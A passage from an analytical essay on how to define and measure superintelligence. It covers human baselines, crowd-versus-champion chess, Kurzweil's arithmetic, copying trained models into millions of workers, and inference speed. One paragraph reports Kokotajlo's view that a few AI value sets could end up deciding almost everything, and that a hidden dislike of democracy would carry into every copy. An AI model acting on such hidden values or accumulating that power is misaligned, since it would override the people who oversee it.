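
The fixed date also has a drawback, because the human team's tools become more outdated every year. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team with 2010 technology would have had to work out many of those shapes by slow laboratory methods, while a biologist today can look up a prediction in minutes. A machine could therefore beat the 2010 team at this task while doing only what a single biologist with a laptop can do now. By 2040, the definition would compare machines with a team whose tools were thirty years out of date.

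Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that human power comes from using tools rather than from raw intelligence, so the fair comparison for a machine is with people who have tools, including AI. They call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025) and replace them with capability (what a system can do) and power (how far it can change its surroundings). They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more jobs to consist of directing AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system. For instance, an AI might negotiate brilliantly but be unable to sign a contract because no court would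 enforce it.

They are right that an unaided person is a poor baseline, since we judge accountants, for example, on work they do with spreadsheets. But if the humans may use every tool, including the machine under test, they can copy its answer and at least tie, unless they are too slow or wrongly overrule it. The strict formula requires the machine to do better than the humans, so hardly any machine could pass, however capable. People who think superintelligence is an incoherent idea may welcome that result, but it follows from how the test is set up.

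Genewein and colleagues considered a definition that accepts the tie. They call it "human obsolescence". A system would count as superintelligent once it did virtually as well alone as it did together with a large group of humans, that is, once

score(system alone) ≈ score(system + humans)

This definition is attractive because it needs no fixed date or imaginary team from 2010, and because a tester could in principle apply it to a given task by running the system with and without human help. Chess engines probably meet it already in chess, since a grandmaster who overrules a modern engine usually makes the move worse. The humans would need the authority to overrule the system and to choose who does what, because otherwise a system that ignored all advice would pass automatically.

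They rejected it anyway, partly because it sets a higher bar than their own definition, perhaps a much higher one. People who work with AI may keep adding something long after AI alone has overtaken the team of experts. This is an objection only if one wants a threshold that machines cross earlier. They also worried that readers would take the name too literally, because even if people could no longer improve a machine's thinking, people would still have to use the machine to produce things that people find worthwhile. That objection is mostly about the name, so a better name might fix it.

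Forecasting shows how much these choices matter. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. They made a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that both predictions are already failing. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) still put the very best human forecasters slightly ahead of the top AI systems, but expected parity in about six months. A few leading human forecasters told its author that they no longer felt confident of beating AI.

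Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that claims of parity compare AI systems with the wrong humans. Good Judgment sells forecasts by "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of prediction, so it has a stake in the answer, but its argument is a good one. The human scores came from July 2024 and from individuals who worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and the company cites randomized trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals. The comparison also relies on a statistical adjustment to compare AI systems' later answers with the old human ones, and the adjustment gets less reliable every month.

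So AI could match the best human forecaster while still trailing the best team, and both sides could be right about the numbers. In the DeepMind definition, Genewein and colleagues freeze the humans' tools at a set date but let an imaginary team do its best with them, whereas the forecasting comparison freezes the humans' actual answers. Astral Codex Ten points to the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in which leading humans and AI systems answer about fifty new questions. A contest like that avoids relying on old answers, but a fair test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would also have to include organised teams.

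### Adding up brains

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known comparison with the whole of humanity in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He expected the Singularity that year, by which he meant the point where technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow.

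AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation. With the figures he used, it goes like this:

1. One brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations a second.
2. There are roughly 10¹⁰ people, if we round up generously, so all living brains together do about 10²⁶ calculations a second.
3. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys hardware that does 10¹⁷ calculations a second.
4. The world then spends about $10¹² a year on computing, which is 10⁹ lots of $1,000. A year's new hardware does 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations a second, the same as all living brains.
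5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations a second. If spending stays the same, a year's new hardware does 10³⁵, a billion times the human total.

On these figures, each year's new machines match humanity in the early 2030s, more than a decade before the Singularity. Kurzweil didn't think that change was profound enough to be called the Singularity. AI Impacts finds this puzzling, and it is hard to see why the threshold should be a billionfold lead when adding the equivalent of every human brain each year would surely be disruptive. The publisher's description of a later book by Kurzweil says people will enhance their own intelligence only "a millionfold" by 2045. That is a different quantity, but it doesn't make the choice of a billion look less arbitrary.

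The inputs are also uncertain. Kurzweil said that some estimates for the brain were 100 times lower than his, and Bostrom's 1998 figures ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷, which would put the human total anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If computing power doubles every year, as Kurzweil said it roughly did, a thousandfold error moves the date by only ten years. But his own forecast needed faster growth. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about fifteen years takes thirty doublings, or one every six months, so he presumably expected the growth itself to speed up.

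A more serious gap is that calculations per second measure what hardware could do with suitable software. A computer as powerful as a brain doesn't do a person's thinking if it only runs a weather simulation. Kurzweil wrote that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and he expected brain scans and computer models of brain regions to supply the software in time. AI Impacts objects that he never compared the speed of that research with the growth of hardware, so his argument doesn't establish that the software would be ready when the hardware was. It also points out that machines can have some advantages over people, such as accuracy, without being better overall.

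AI Impacts makes a smaller complaint that Kurzweil compares all the brains in existence with the hardware made in one year, when he should have used all the hardware in existence. The two amounts of hardware are probably fairly similar if computers last only a few years.

Even with perfect software, the sum wouldn't show whether machines meet the total-output standard, because it measures capacity rather than work. It includes every living brain, even those of babies and people who are asleep. Someone with a 40-hour job works for less than a quarter of the week, and even then much of the brain is busy with seeing and moving. If machines used their hardware as efficiently as brains do, they could therefore overtake humanity's output with much less than 10²⁶ calculations a second.

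The sum is even less relevant to the best-group standard. Adding up the brains of eight billion people implies that twice as many people would always be twice as capable. *Superintelligence 5* mentions work that ten people working in parallel would finish only a bit sooner than one, depending on how much they vary and whether they find a clever way to complement each other.

### Two chess games against the World

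Chess offers a rare direct comparison between a crowd and a top individual. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the top-ranked player, played one game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team played whichever move got the most votes, even if it fell short of a majority. The organisers feared that the crowd would blunder early, as crowds had before; Anatoly Karpov, another world champion, had easily beaten a voting crowd in 1996. So they recruited four strong young players to analyse each position and recommend moves, and gave the voters 18 hours to discuss and decide. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

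The World Team played far better than an average member could have, but mainly because a few people organised it. One of the four analysts, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a shared tree of possible moves and added other people's suggestions and refutations. Much stronger players began sending her their ideas. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, even when the other three analysts all preferred a different move.

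By move 50 only seven pieces were left, too many for the perfect endgame databases of 1999, but later databases showed that the position was still a draw. The voters went wrong at move 54, when they followed Krush again and rejected a move by another analyst, Étienne Bacrot, that would have held the draw. Four moves later Krush's advice arrived late because of an email mix-up, and the voters chose a weaker move than hers by 49% to 44%, although the position was already lost. At move 59 some disgruntled players promoted a deliberate blunder, and Microsoft, which hosted the game, cancelled the vote because of ballot stuffing. A lone player has none of these problems, though Kasparov wasn't entirely alone, since he sometimes consulted two other players. He also admitted afterwards that he had read the team's public discussions during the game.

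In 2025 the world number one, Magnus Carlsen, played a similar game on Chess.com. It used freestyle chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. Each side had 24 hours per move, according to KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, and the crowd again chose by voting. The game lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). The crowd, which had grown to more than 143,000 players, forced a draw after 32 moves by repeating the position three times. Chess.com had predicted a comfortable win for Carlsen, according to Newser's *A Stunning Result in 'Magnus Carlsen vs. the World'*.

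The team nearly blundered on the fifth move. According to TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, 35% of the voters chose a move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and it fell only 700 votes short of winning. After that the team became more organised. Five coaches helped it analyse positions, and its members wrote more than 30,000 forum comments. One coach said they began trying to spot tempting moves that might lose the game before the vote. Carlsen praised the team's play as "very, very sound chess", though not very enterprising.

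The number of people voting on an average move was also much smaller than the number who joined. TarjeiJS gives a total of 508,000 votes. Over 32 moves, that is about 16,000 a move, or roughly one vote for every nine people who had joined by the end.

Chess ability does not add up like Kurzweil's calculations per second, or 143,000 players would have easily beaten Carlsen. Crowds in this series have scored half a point in three games against world-class players, including a loss by about 70,000 people to Viswanathan Anand in 2024. Three games are too few to show how strong such crowds are, and voting is probably not the best way to organise one. A well-organised team might consist of the five strongest members, with a few dozen others checking their ideas. Giving everyone else a vote could easily make the team worse. The best-group standard compares a machine with that small team, or with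 Carlsen alone if he would play better without help. The total-output standard counts all 143,000 players, because they could play each other and finish about 70,000 games in the time Carlsen finished one.

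## Copying: how one trained system becomes millions of workers

Chess.com had to persuade 143,000 people to play against Carlsen. With enough computers, a company could start 143,000 copies of a trained chess model in an afternoon, and each would play as well as the original. So copying might let a system no better than one person match a large group of people. Whether the system could match all of humanity depends partly on how many copies its owner can run.

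### What a copy contains

Copying a model means copying its file of weights. A trillion weights at one byte each make a one-terabyte file, which takes about 80 seconds to send over a data-centre connection of 100 gigabits a second.

Starting a new instance often doesn't require a new copy of the file. The chips that hold one copy can serve many instances at once, by fetching each weight from memory and applying it to the next token of every instance before moving on to the next weight. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's own benchmark figures for agents, which are instances that work through long tasks by themselves. One GB300 chip supports 57.5 agents at once, while an older H200 supports 1.4. Nvidia is selling the newer chip, so the comparison may favor it.

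An operator can copy an instance's memory too. This memory, which engineers call a KV cache, holds intermediate results for everything the instance has read or written, so the computer doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. Suppose an instance has spent a day reading a company's accounts. The operator can save its memory and start 1,000 instances from that point, each with the same information about the accounts as the original. The instances then diverge as each one reads and writes different things. Genewein and colleagues liken the code to DNA and the memory state to a lifetime's experience. They add that an operator can back up an instance, halt it, and resume it whenever there is work for it.

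People can't be copied this way. Training a doctor takes years, and the second doctor takes as long as the first. When an experienced engineer retires, colleagues can slowly learn some of what the engineer knew from conversations and notes. With software, the developer can divide the cost of training among all the copies. If training costs $1 billion, the training cost per worker is $1,000 when the developer runs the equivalent of a million workers, and $100 when it runs the equivalent of ten million.

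Copies can also share what they learn later. A developer can give one instance extra training in, say, tax law and then run as many copies of it as customers want. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical copies could even share the raw adjustments to their weights, which would be much faster than conversation. But they add that records of someone else's experience may not be enough for learning to make decisions. A video of a driver, for example, doesn't show what would have happened if the driver had braked earlier.

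Running copies of a trained model costs more than making them. Carl Shulman, who studies the economics of advanced AI, points out in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* that anyone can make a hundred copies of Microsoft Windows, but a hundred computers cost a hundred times as much as one. Every token a model processes takes computation, and each instance's memory takes up space on fast memory chips, which are scarce. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, used 7.3 trillion tokens, while human users accounted for 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens were text they were rereading, and storing that text adds to the memory shortage. A developer can run only as many instances as its chips and memory allow, however many copies of the model it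 stores.

### How many workers the training hardware could run

A developer that has just finished training a model owns or rents many chips that are now idle. A short calculation shows how much work the model could do on them.

Let N be the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. To process one token, the computer multiplies each weight by some number and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per weight, or 2N per token.

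Training takes more computation because the computer also works out how to change the weights. After processing a token, it goes back through the network and does about two more multiplications and two more additions per weight. Half of this work traces the error back to earlier parts of the network, and the other half calculates how each weight should change. This adds 4N operations, for a total of 6N per token and 6ND for the whole training run.

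If the developer spends the same amount of computation on running the model, the number of tokens it can process is

6ND / 2N = 3D

The size of the model cancels out because a bigger model takes more compute to train and to run, by the same factor. This also holds for models that use only some of their weights for each token, as long as N is the number of weights used per token.

Suppose D, the number of training tokens, is 30 trillion. The computation used for training could then process 90 trillion tokens when running the trained model. If training took 100 days and the chips perform computation at the same rate afterwards, they could process 900 billion tokens a day.

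A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI activity that does the work of one person over the same time. If a model uses a million tokens to do one person's work for a day, then 900 billion tokens a day is equivalent to the work of 900,000 people.

Fewer than 900,000 instances can do the work of 900,000 people. Averaged over the 86,400 seconds in a day, the hardware processes about 10 million tokens a second. If each instance handles 50 tokens a second, about 208,000 of them are running at any moment. Each does the work of about four people, partly because it runs 24 hours a day.

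The estimate that a person's day of work equals a million tokens is the least certain number in the calculation. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates it in two ways. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI on work with known human completion times. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full day.

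These estimates differ by a factor of more than 30, and the right number surely depends on the job. Denain and colleagues note that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. Varying the assumption tenfold each way covers their whole range:

| Tokens for one day of human work | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9 million |
| 1 million | 900,000 |
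| 10 million | 90,000 |

The hardware used for a training run of this size could afterward run enough copies of the system to equal anything from a small city's workforce to a large country's civil service. Several other factors could change this estimate.

Chips usually work less efficiently when they run a model than when they train one. Training processes huge blocks of text at once. A running instance writes one token at a time, and the chip may spend much of its time waiting for data to arrive from memory, especially when the instance has to process a lot of earlier text. Denain and colleagues assume that running a model uses 5% to 30% of a chip's theoretical speed. If training used 40% of that speed and running uses 10%, the 900,000 workers become 225,000.

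Many models also write long hidden reasoning before they answer, so a reply of 200 tokens may have taken 20,000. Anyone who counts only the visible text will far underestimate the computation a day's work takes, and so far overestimate the number of workers.

But the number of tokens needed for a given result can fall quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, the model o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same result. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell less, though still threefold in eight months.

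The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. According to Epoch AI, this was a small part of the total cost for OpenAI's first reasoning models. If it grew to equal the rest of training, the total computation would double, enough to process 6D tokens, or 180 trillion. The number of workers would double only if the developer had used twice as many chips. If it had used the same chips for twice as long, it could still run only 900,000 workers at a time. Reinforcement learning also teaches models to make good use of longer outputs, which raises the number of tokens per task.

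The number of workers at any moment therefore depends on how many chips the developer has, which the size of the training run indicates only roughly. A company with ten times as much hardware as it used for training could run ten times as many workers as the training hardware alone could.

### Published estimates

The best-known early estimate is much higher. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky (2022) imagined that someone develops the first human-level AI around 2036. He calculated that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He put this at 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. He also expected the number to grow quickly, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies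 on the hardware they had.

Karnofsky took his estimates of computing power from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which assumed that training such a system would take vastly more computing power than running it. At a million tokens a day each, 300 million workers would process about 110 quadrillion tokens in a year. Under the 3D rule, the system would have to be trained on about 36 quadrillion tokens, more than a thousand times as many as in the example above. If developers can reach human level with much less training than he assumed, they may get there sooner but with far fewer copies at the start.

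An estimate for GPT-4 fits the simple calculation better. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a claim that OpenAI's training chips could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each producing 10 words a second. Together they would produce about 350 billion tokens a day, as much as 350,000 workers producing a million tokens a day each.

The same post quotes the well-known phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his estimate that the resources used to train the model could run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks companies will have enough hardware for this by about 2027. One million instances at those speeds would do as much work as 10 to 100 million people working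 around the clock. A week has 168 hours and a normal working week has about 40, so this is equivalent to 42 to 420 million full-time employees. Amodei accepts that slow laboratory equipment or software could slow the instances down. An instance that spends most of its time waiting for an experiment to finish would do much less work than this calculation assumes.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, gives similar numbers. It projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its computing power. By the same arithmetic, those copies would do the work of about 210 million full-time employees.

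Denain and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's existing hardware for running models in 2025 was equivalent to about 480,000 H100s (a common Nvidia chip), enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. They checked this against ChatGPT's traffic, which they put at 4 billion messages a day. At about 4,000 tokens per message, with some allowance for business customers, that comes to around 20 trillion tokens a day. They settled on 19 trillion. Dividing that by 240,000 tokens per worker gives 80 million workers, while an estimate based on METR's tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Their combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers and a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

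The number of workers also depends heavily on the method used to estimate it. If you divide OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of what one brain does (10¹⁵ operations a second), you get only about 100,000 workers. With Bostrom's range of estimates for the brain, the answer ranges from about 1,000 to over a million. Counting tokens seems the better method because it starts from what the models use to finish a task, and what a brain uses tells us little about that.

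The 7 million figure is out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's total computing power reached the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025, while Denain and colleagues had assumed 1.1 million. If nothing else changed, the higher estimate would raise their median to about 11 million.

The largest estimates count every company's chips. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because this supply limits how many chips can be made. It estimates how many chips the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 would support, and how many agents each chip could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports the result as 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million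 full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

Roughly 3.6 billion people in the world have jobs. The table compares the estimates with that number, using full-time hours for the AI side.

| Estimate | Hardware | Human-equivalent workers | Share of the world's workforce |
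|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | One training run's chips | 90,000 to 9 million | 0.0025% to 0.25% |
| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | 7 million (median) | 0.2% |
| Amodei, per million instances | One training run's chips, about 2027 | 42 to 420 million | 1% to 12% |
| AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's chips, end of 2027 | 210 million | 6% |
| Karnofsky | Training chips of the first human-level AI | Several hundred million | About 10% |
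| Li and Bye, frontier models | Chips from all companies, 2025–27 | 140 to 700 million | 4% to 19% |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chips from all companies, 2025–27 | 8 billion | 220% |

Only the figure in the last row exceeds the human workforce, and even that doesn't show that those chips would meet the total-output standard. Li and Bye count hours of work and say that its quality varies. An hour from an agent that makes no progress counts as much as an hour from one that fixes the bug. Denain and colleagues limit their figure of 7 million to tasks that AI could already do, and warn that current systems can't do everything people can, however much computation they use.

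Some of the bias also runs in the other direction. Agents often work faster than people, which a count of hours doesn't capture. Many of the world's 3.6 billion workers also spend most of their day on physical work, so matching humanity's cognitive output would take fewer human-equivalent workers than the table implies. But students, parents and retired people do plenty of cognitive work that isn't included in employment figures.

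Total output also depends on how much of the capacity is used. Li and Bye estimate that if only a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. On recent trends, their revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices may fall, or the agents may have less work to do than their makers hoped, which could leave some idle.

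### How fast the numbers are growing

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Much of the difference comes from newer chips better suited to this work, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate a much faster rate of about 25 times a year. They multiply two trends:

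- Computing power for running models grows about 2.5 times a year.
- Running a model of fixed ability gets about 10 times cheaper each year, because developers find ways to get the same performance from smaller models.

The growth in hardware seems solid. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The factor of 10 is less certain. One piece of evidence is that the price per million tokens fell from $20 for GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to about $0.04 for a better model less than three years later. But prices also fall when companies compete harder or accept lower profits. Genewein and colleagues separate the computing cost from these effects and estimate that it falls at least fourfold a year for the same work.

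The figures of 4.6 and 25 mostly measure different things. Li's 4.6 seems to measure what the hardware can run, while MacAskill and Moorhouse's 25 also includes the gain from replacing last year's model with a smaller one that is just as good. Starting from 7 million workers, growth of 4.6 times a year would reach 3.6 billion in about four years, and growth of 25 times a year would do so in about two.

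Growth of 25 times a year is an increase of 2,400%, while the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore conclude that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's. They don't expect the full rate to last, because training runs will hit limits on power and chip supply. Their more cautious estimate for the coming decade is just over 10 times a year.

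Developers may also prefer better workers to more workers. The 25-fold figure assumes that they use all their gains to run more copies of equal ability. In practice, customers usually want the newest model, which may cost more to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this makes their figure an underestimate, since a few smarter researchers can be worth more than many ordinary ones. They may well be right about research effort, but the number of copies could then grow more slowly than 25 times a year even while AI is improving quickly.

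### What counts as one system

All the definitions of superintelligence refer to "a system" or "an intellect", and copying makes it unclear what counts as one. It could be a single instance, all the instances that one operator directs towards a common goal, or every copy of the same model, whoever is using it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, prefers the widest answer. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest AIs, and said that this would amount to "basically 10 minds". He reasons that because the copies share the same values, a handful of sets of values would end up deciding almost everything. Counting this way makes sense if the question is who will have power. If a model's training has given it a hidden dislike of democracy, every copy has the same dislike.

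Treating all copies with the same weights as one system is less convincing as an answer to who does the work. Two copies of one model can represent opposite sides in a lawsuit, and nobody would add their efforts together as if they were a team. All the copies of Excel do far more arithmetic than humanity could, but it would be strange to call them one accountant. Shared weights are also an awkward boundary for a system. If a developer gives some copies extra training in law and others extra training in chemistry, it now has two models with slightly different weights. By this definition one system has become two, although the same chips are doing the same work as before.

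Genewein and colleagues don't require the instances that make up a superintelligence to share a purpose. Amodei says that each of the million copies he describes could act independently on unrelated tasks. Copies that never communicated might produce a lot, but they could not complete a project that requires coordination, such as building an aeroplane.

Suppose each instance of a model is as good as a competent professional, and the developer runs the equivalent of 200 million workers on its own projects while customers around the world run another 5 billion.

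| What counts as the system | Best-group standard | Total-output standard |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | Fails | Fails |
| The developer's 200 million workers | May pass, if their work adds up | Fails |
| All 5.2 billion workers | Unclear, because they never work together | Probably passes |

The same model counts as superintelligent in only some rows, although its weights and behavior are identical in all of them. Two people could agree on every fact about the model, and even on which standard to use, and still disagree about whether superintelligence exists yet.

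The best-group standard seems to fit the middle row. It measures the best result on a single problem, so someone or something has to direct the instances to that problem. If we compare only potential, it would be fair to imagine an ideal operator for the copies, since the standard lets us imagine an ideal team of humans. But if the customers' 5 billion workers are busy with other tasks and nobody has the authority to reassign them, they don't help with the problem and are no more dangerous than before.

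The total-output standard fits the bottom row better. It adds up the work of every living person, including people who have never met, so it should add up the work of separate copies too. It could also include different models from competing companies, but then it would measure the AI industry rather than any one system. This matters for the estimates above because Li and Bye's 140 to 700 million workers would belong to many owners. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

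The choice also determines whether the DeepMind definition is within reach. Its team of 30,000 experts works for ten years, or about 72 million working days. One instance that does the work of four people would need about 46,000 years to do that much work, while the 900,000 workers in the example would need 80 days. If a day's work takes 10 million tokens rather than one million, they would need 800 days, which is longer than the roughly one year the definition allows. These figures assume that each copy is as good as an expert and that a million copies can usefully share one problem, which is far from certain.

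A law against superintelligence also has to define "system". If the word means one instance, a developer can stay below a collective threshold while running a billion instances. If it means every copy, a developer could break the law without changing its model, because its customers bought more chips. Counting the instances that one operator can direct avoids both results, but regulators would need to know how many instances each operator runs, which is hard to find out. Epoch AI says that OpenAI is the only leading AI developer to have directly disclosed even its total computing capacity over time.

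## Speed: running one mind faster

An operator with a fixed supply of chips can run many instances slowly or a few instances fast. Both options count as the same number of human-equivalent workers, because 100 instances at normal speed and one instance at 100 times that speed finish the same number of steps in a day. But in many tasks each step depends on the one before, as in a proof, where extra instances can't start on line 40 until line 39 is written.

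Serial speed is how fast one instance completes steps that must follow one another. For a language model, it is usually measured in tokens per second per instance. It differs from a chip's clock rate. An H100 runs at nearly two billion clock cycles a second, but a large model running on H100s may write only 50 tokens in that time. Serial speed also differs from total output, which adds up the tokens from all instances. An operator that doubles its chips can double its total output without making any instance faster.

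### Why writing is slow

To write a token, the computer passes the text so far through the model's layers in order, multiplying by the weights at each layer. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. Then the computer starts again from the first layer, because the next token depends on the one just picked. Reading is much faster, because all the tokens of a document already exist and the chips can process thousands of them at once. Genewein and colleagues note that current models can read several books within seconds.

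The main obstacle to fast writing is the time a chip takes to read the model's weights from memory. Erdil (2025) sets out the arithmetic in *Inference economics of language models*. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, which fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 chip can fetch 3.3 terabytes a second from its memory, so it would need 42 milliseconds to fetch all the weights. It must do this for every token, which limits it to about 24 tokens a second. The calculations for one token take only 0.14 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time.

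Operators fill this idle time by having the chip use each weight it fetches for many instances. In Erdil's simplest model:

time per token = the larger of (bytes of weights / memory bandwidth) and (2 × N × b / operations per second)

Here N is the number of weights and b is the number of instances the chip serves at once. With these figures, the two terms are equal when b is about 300. Adding instances slows the others down only when b exceeds that number. In practice the slowdown starts earlier, because the chip also has to fetch each instance's memory of its task.

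To make a single instance faster, the operator can split the weights among several chips, so that each has fewer to fetch. But the chips then have to combine their results after each multiplication before any of them can continue. Erdil counts four of these exchanges per layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, which makes 320 exchanges for every token, and each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. Erdil's simplified formula for H100s gives these results:

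| Chips | Fetching weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 89 |
| 9 | 4.7 ms | 1.3 ms | 167 |
| 25 | 1.7 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

The best number is about 26 chips. Beyond that, more hardware makes the model slower, even if money is no object.

One way to raise this limit is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. A correction step ensures that the output still follows the large model's probabilities. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B runs 66% faster at the same cost per token if it accepts four guesses in five.

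Another way is to build a different chip. Cerebras (2026) uses a whole silicon wafer as one chip and puts 44 gigabytes of memory beside the circuits that do the arithmetic. The wafer's memory bandwidth is 21 petabytes a second, about 6,000 times that of an H100. A large model still needs several wafers, but each one holds complete layers, so the wafers exchange much less data.

### Fewer instances, faster

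Erdil's estimates for DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, show that pushing each instance to its top speed can greatly reduce total output. An efficient set-up uses 54 H100s to serve 247 instances at 116 tokens a second each. The fastest uses 14 H100s to serve a single instance at 215 tokens a second. With 54 chips, one could run three fast instances and have 12 chips left over. Each would be not quite twice as fast, but total output would fall from about 28,700 tokens a second to 645.

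That is the extreme end of the range. Newer hardware has moved the whole curve, but Nvidia's charts for its Rubin chips have the same general shape. ServeTheHome reports from the 2026 Hot Chips conference that total output can drop "pretty hard" as the operator raises the speed each user gets.

Prices reflect the same trade-off. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, customers who can wait pay half the standard rate, and customers who want Fast mode pay double. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model, with the same capabilities, at up to 2.5 times the usual tokens per second for a higher price.

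### How fast models are now

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol could write up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, up to 14 times its standard speed, which would then be about 54 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises more than 80 tokens a second, 99% of the time, for the cheaper Fast mode. GPT-6 Astra also has an Ultrafast mode, which runs on ordinary Nvidia graphics chips and is up to eight times faster than its standard mode, according to Harris (2026) in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*.

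Open models can be faster still. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, 23 times the median provider's speed. NVIDIA reports 3,400 tokens a second on its Groq 3 LPX hardware for Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model.

The table compares these speeds with typical human rates, counting a token as three quarters of a word.

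| | Tokens per second | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing | 1 | 40 |
| Person speaking | 3 | 150 |
| Person reading silently | 5 | 240 |
| Kimi K2.6, median provider | 43 | 1,900 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | About 54 | 2,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | 34,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 44,000 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,400 | 153,000 |

Even the slower models write more than ten times faster than people speak, but a token isn't a fixed amount of thought, so writing speed doesn't show how fast they think. At 50 tokens a second, one instance would take between 33 minutes and 5.6 hours to write all the tokens that GPT-5 typically used on METR's one-hour software tasks, so it might be faster or much slower than a person. At 750 tokens a second, it would take between 2 and 22 minutes.

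People also do a lot of thinking without words, such as recognizing a face or sensing that a chess position is dangerous. A small model can write faster than a large one but get less done with each token. A better measure of thinking speed is how long a system takes to finish a task as well as a person would. That time has to be measured separately for each kind of task and can't be worked out from a chip's specifications.

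### The sped-up mind

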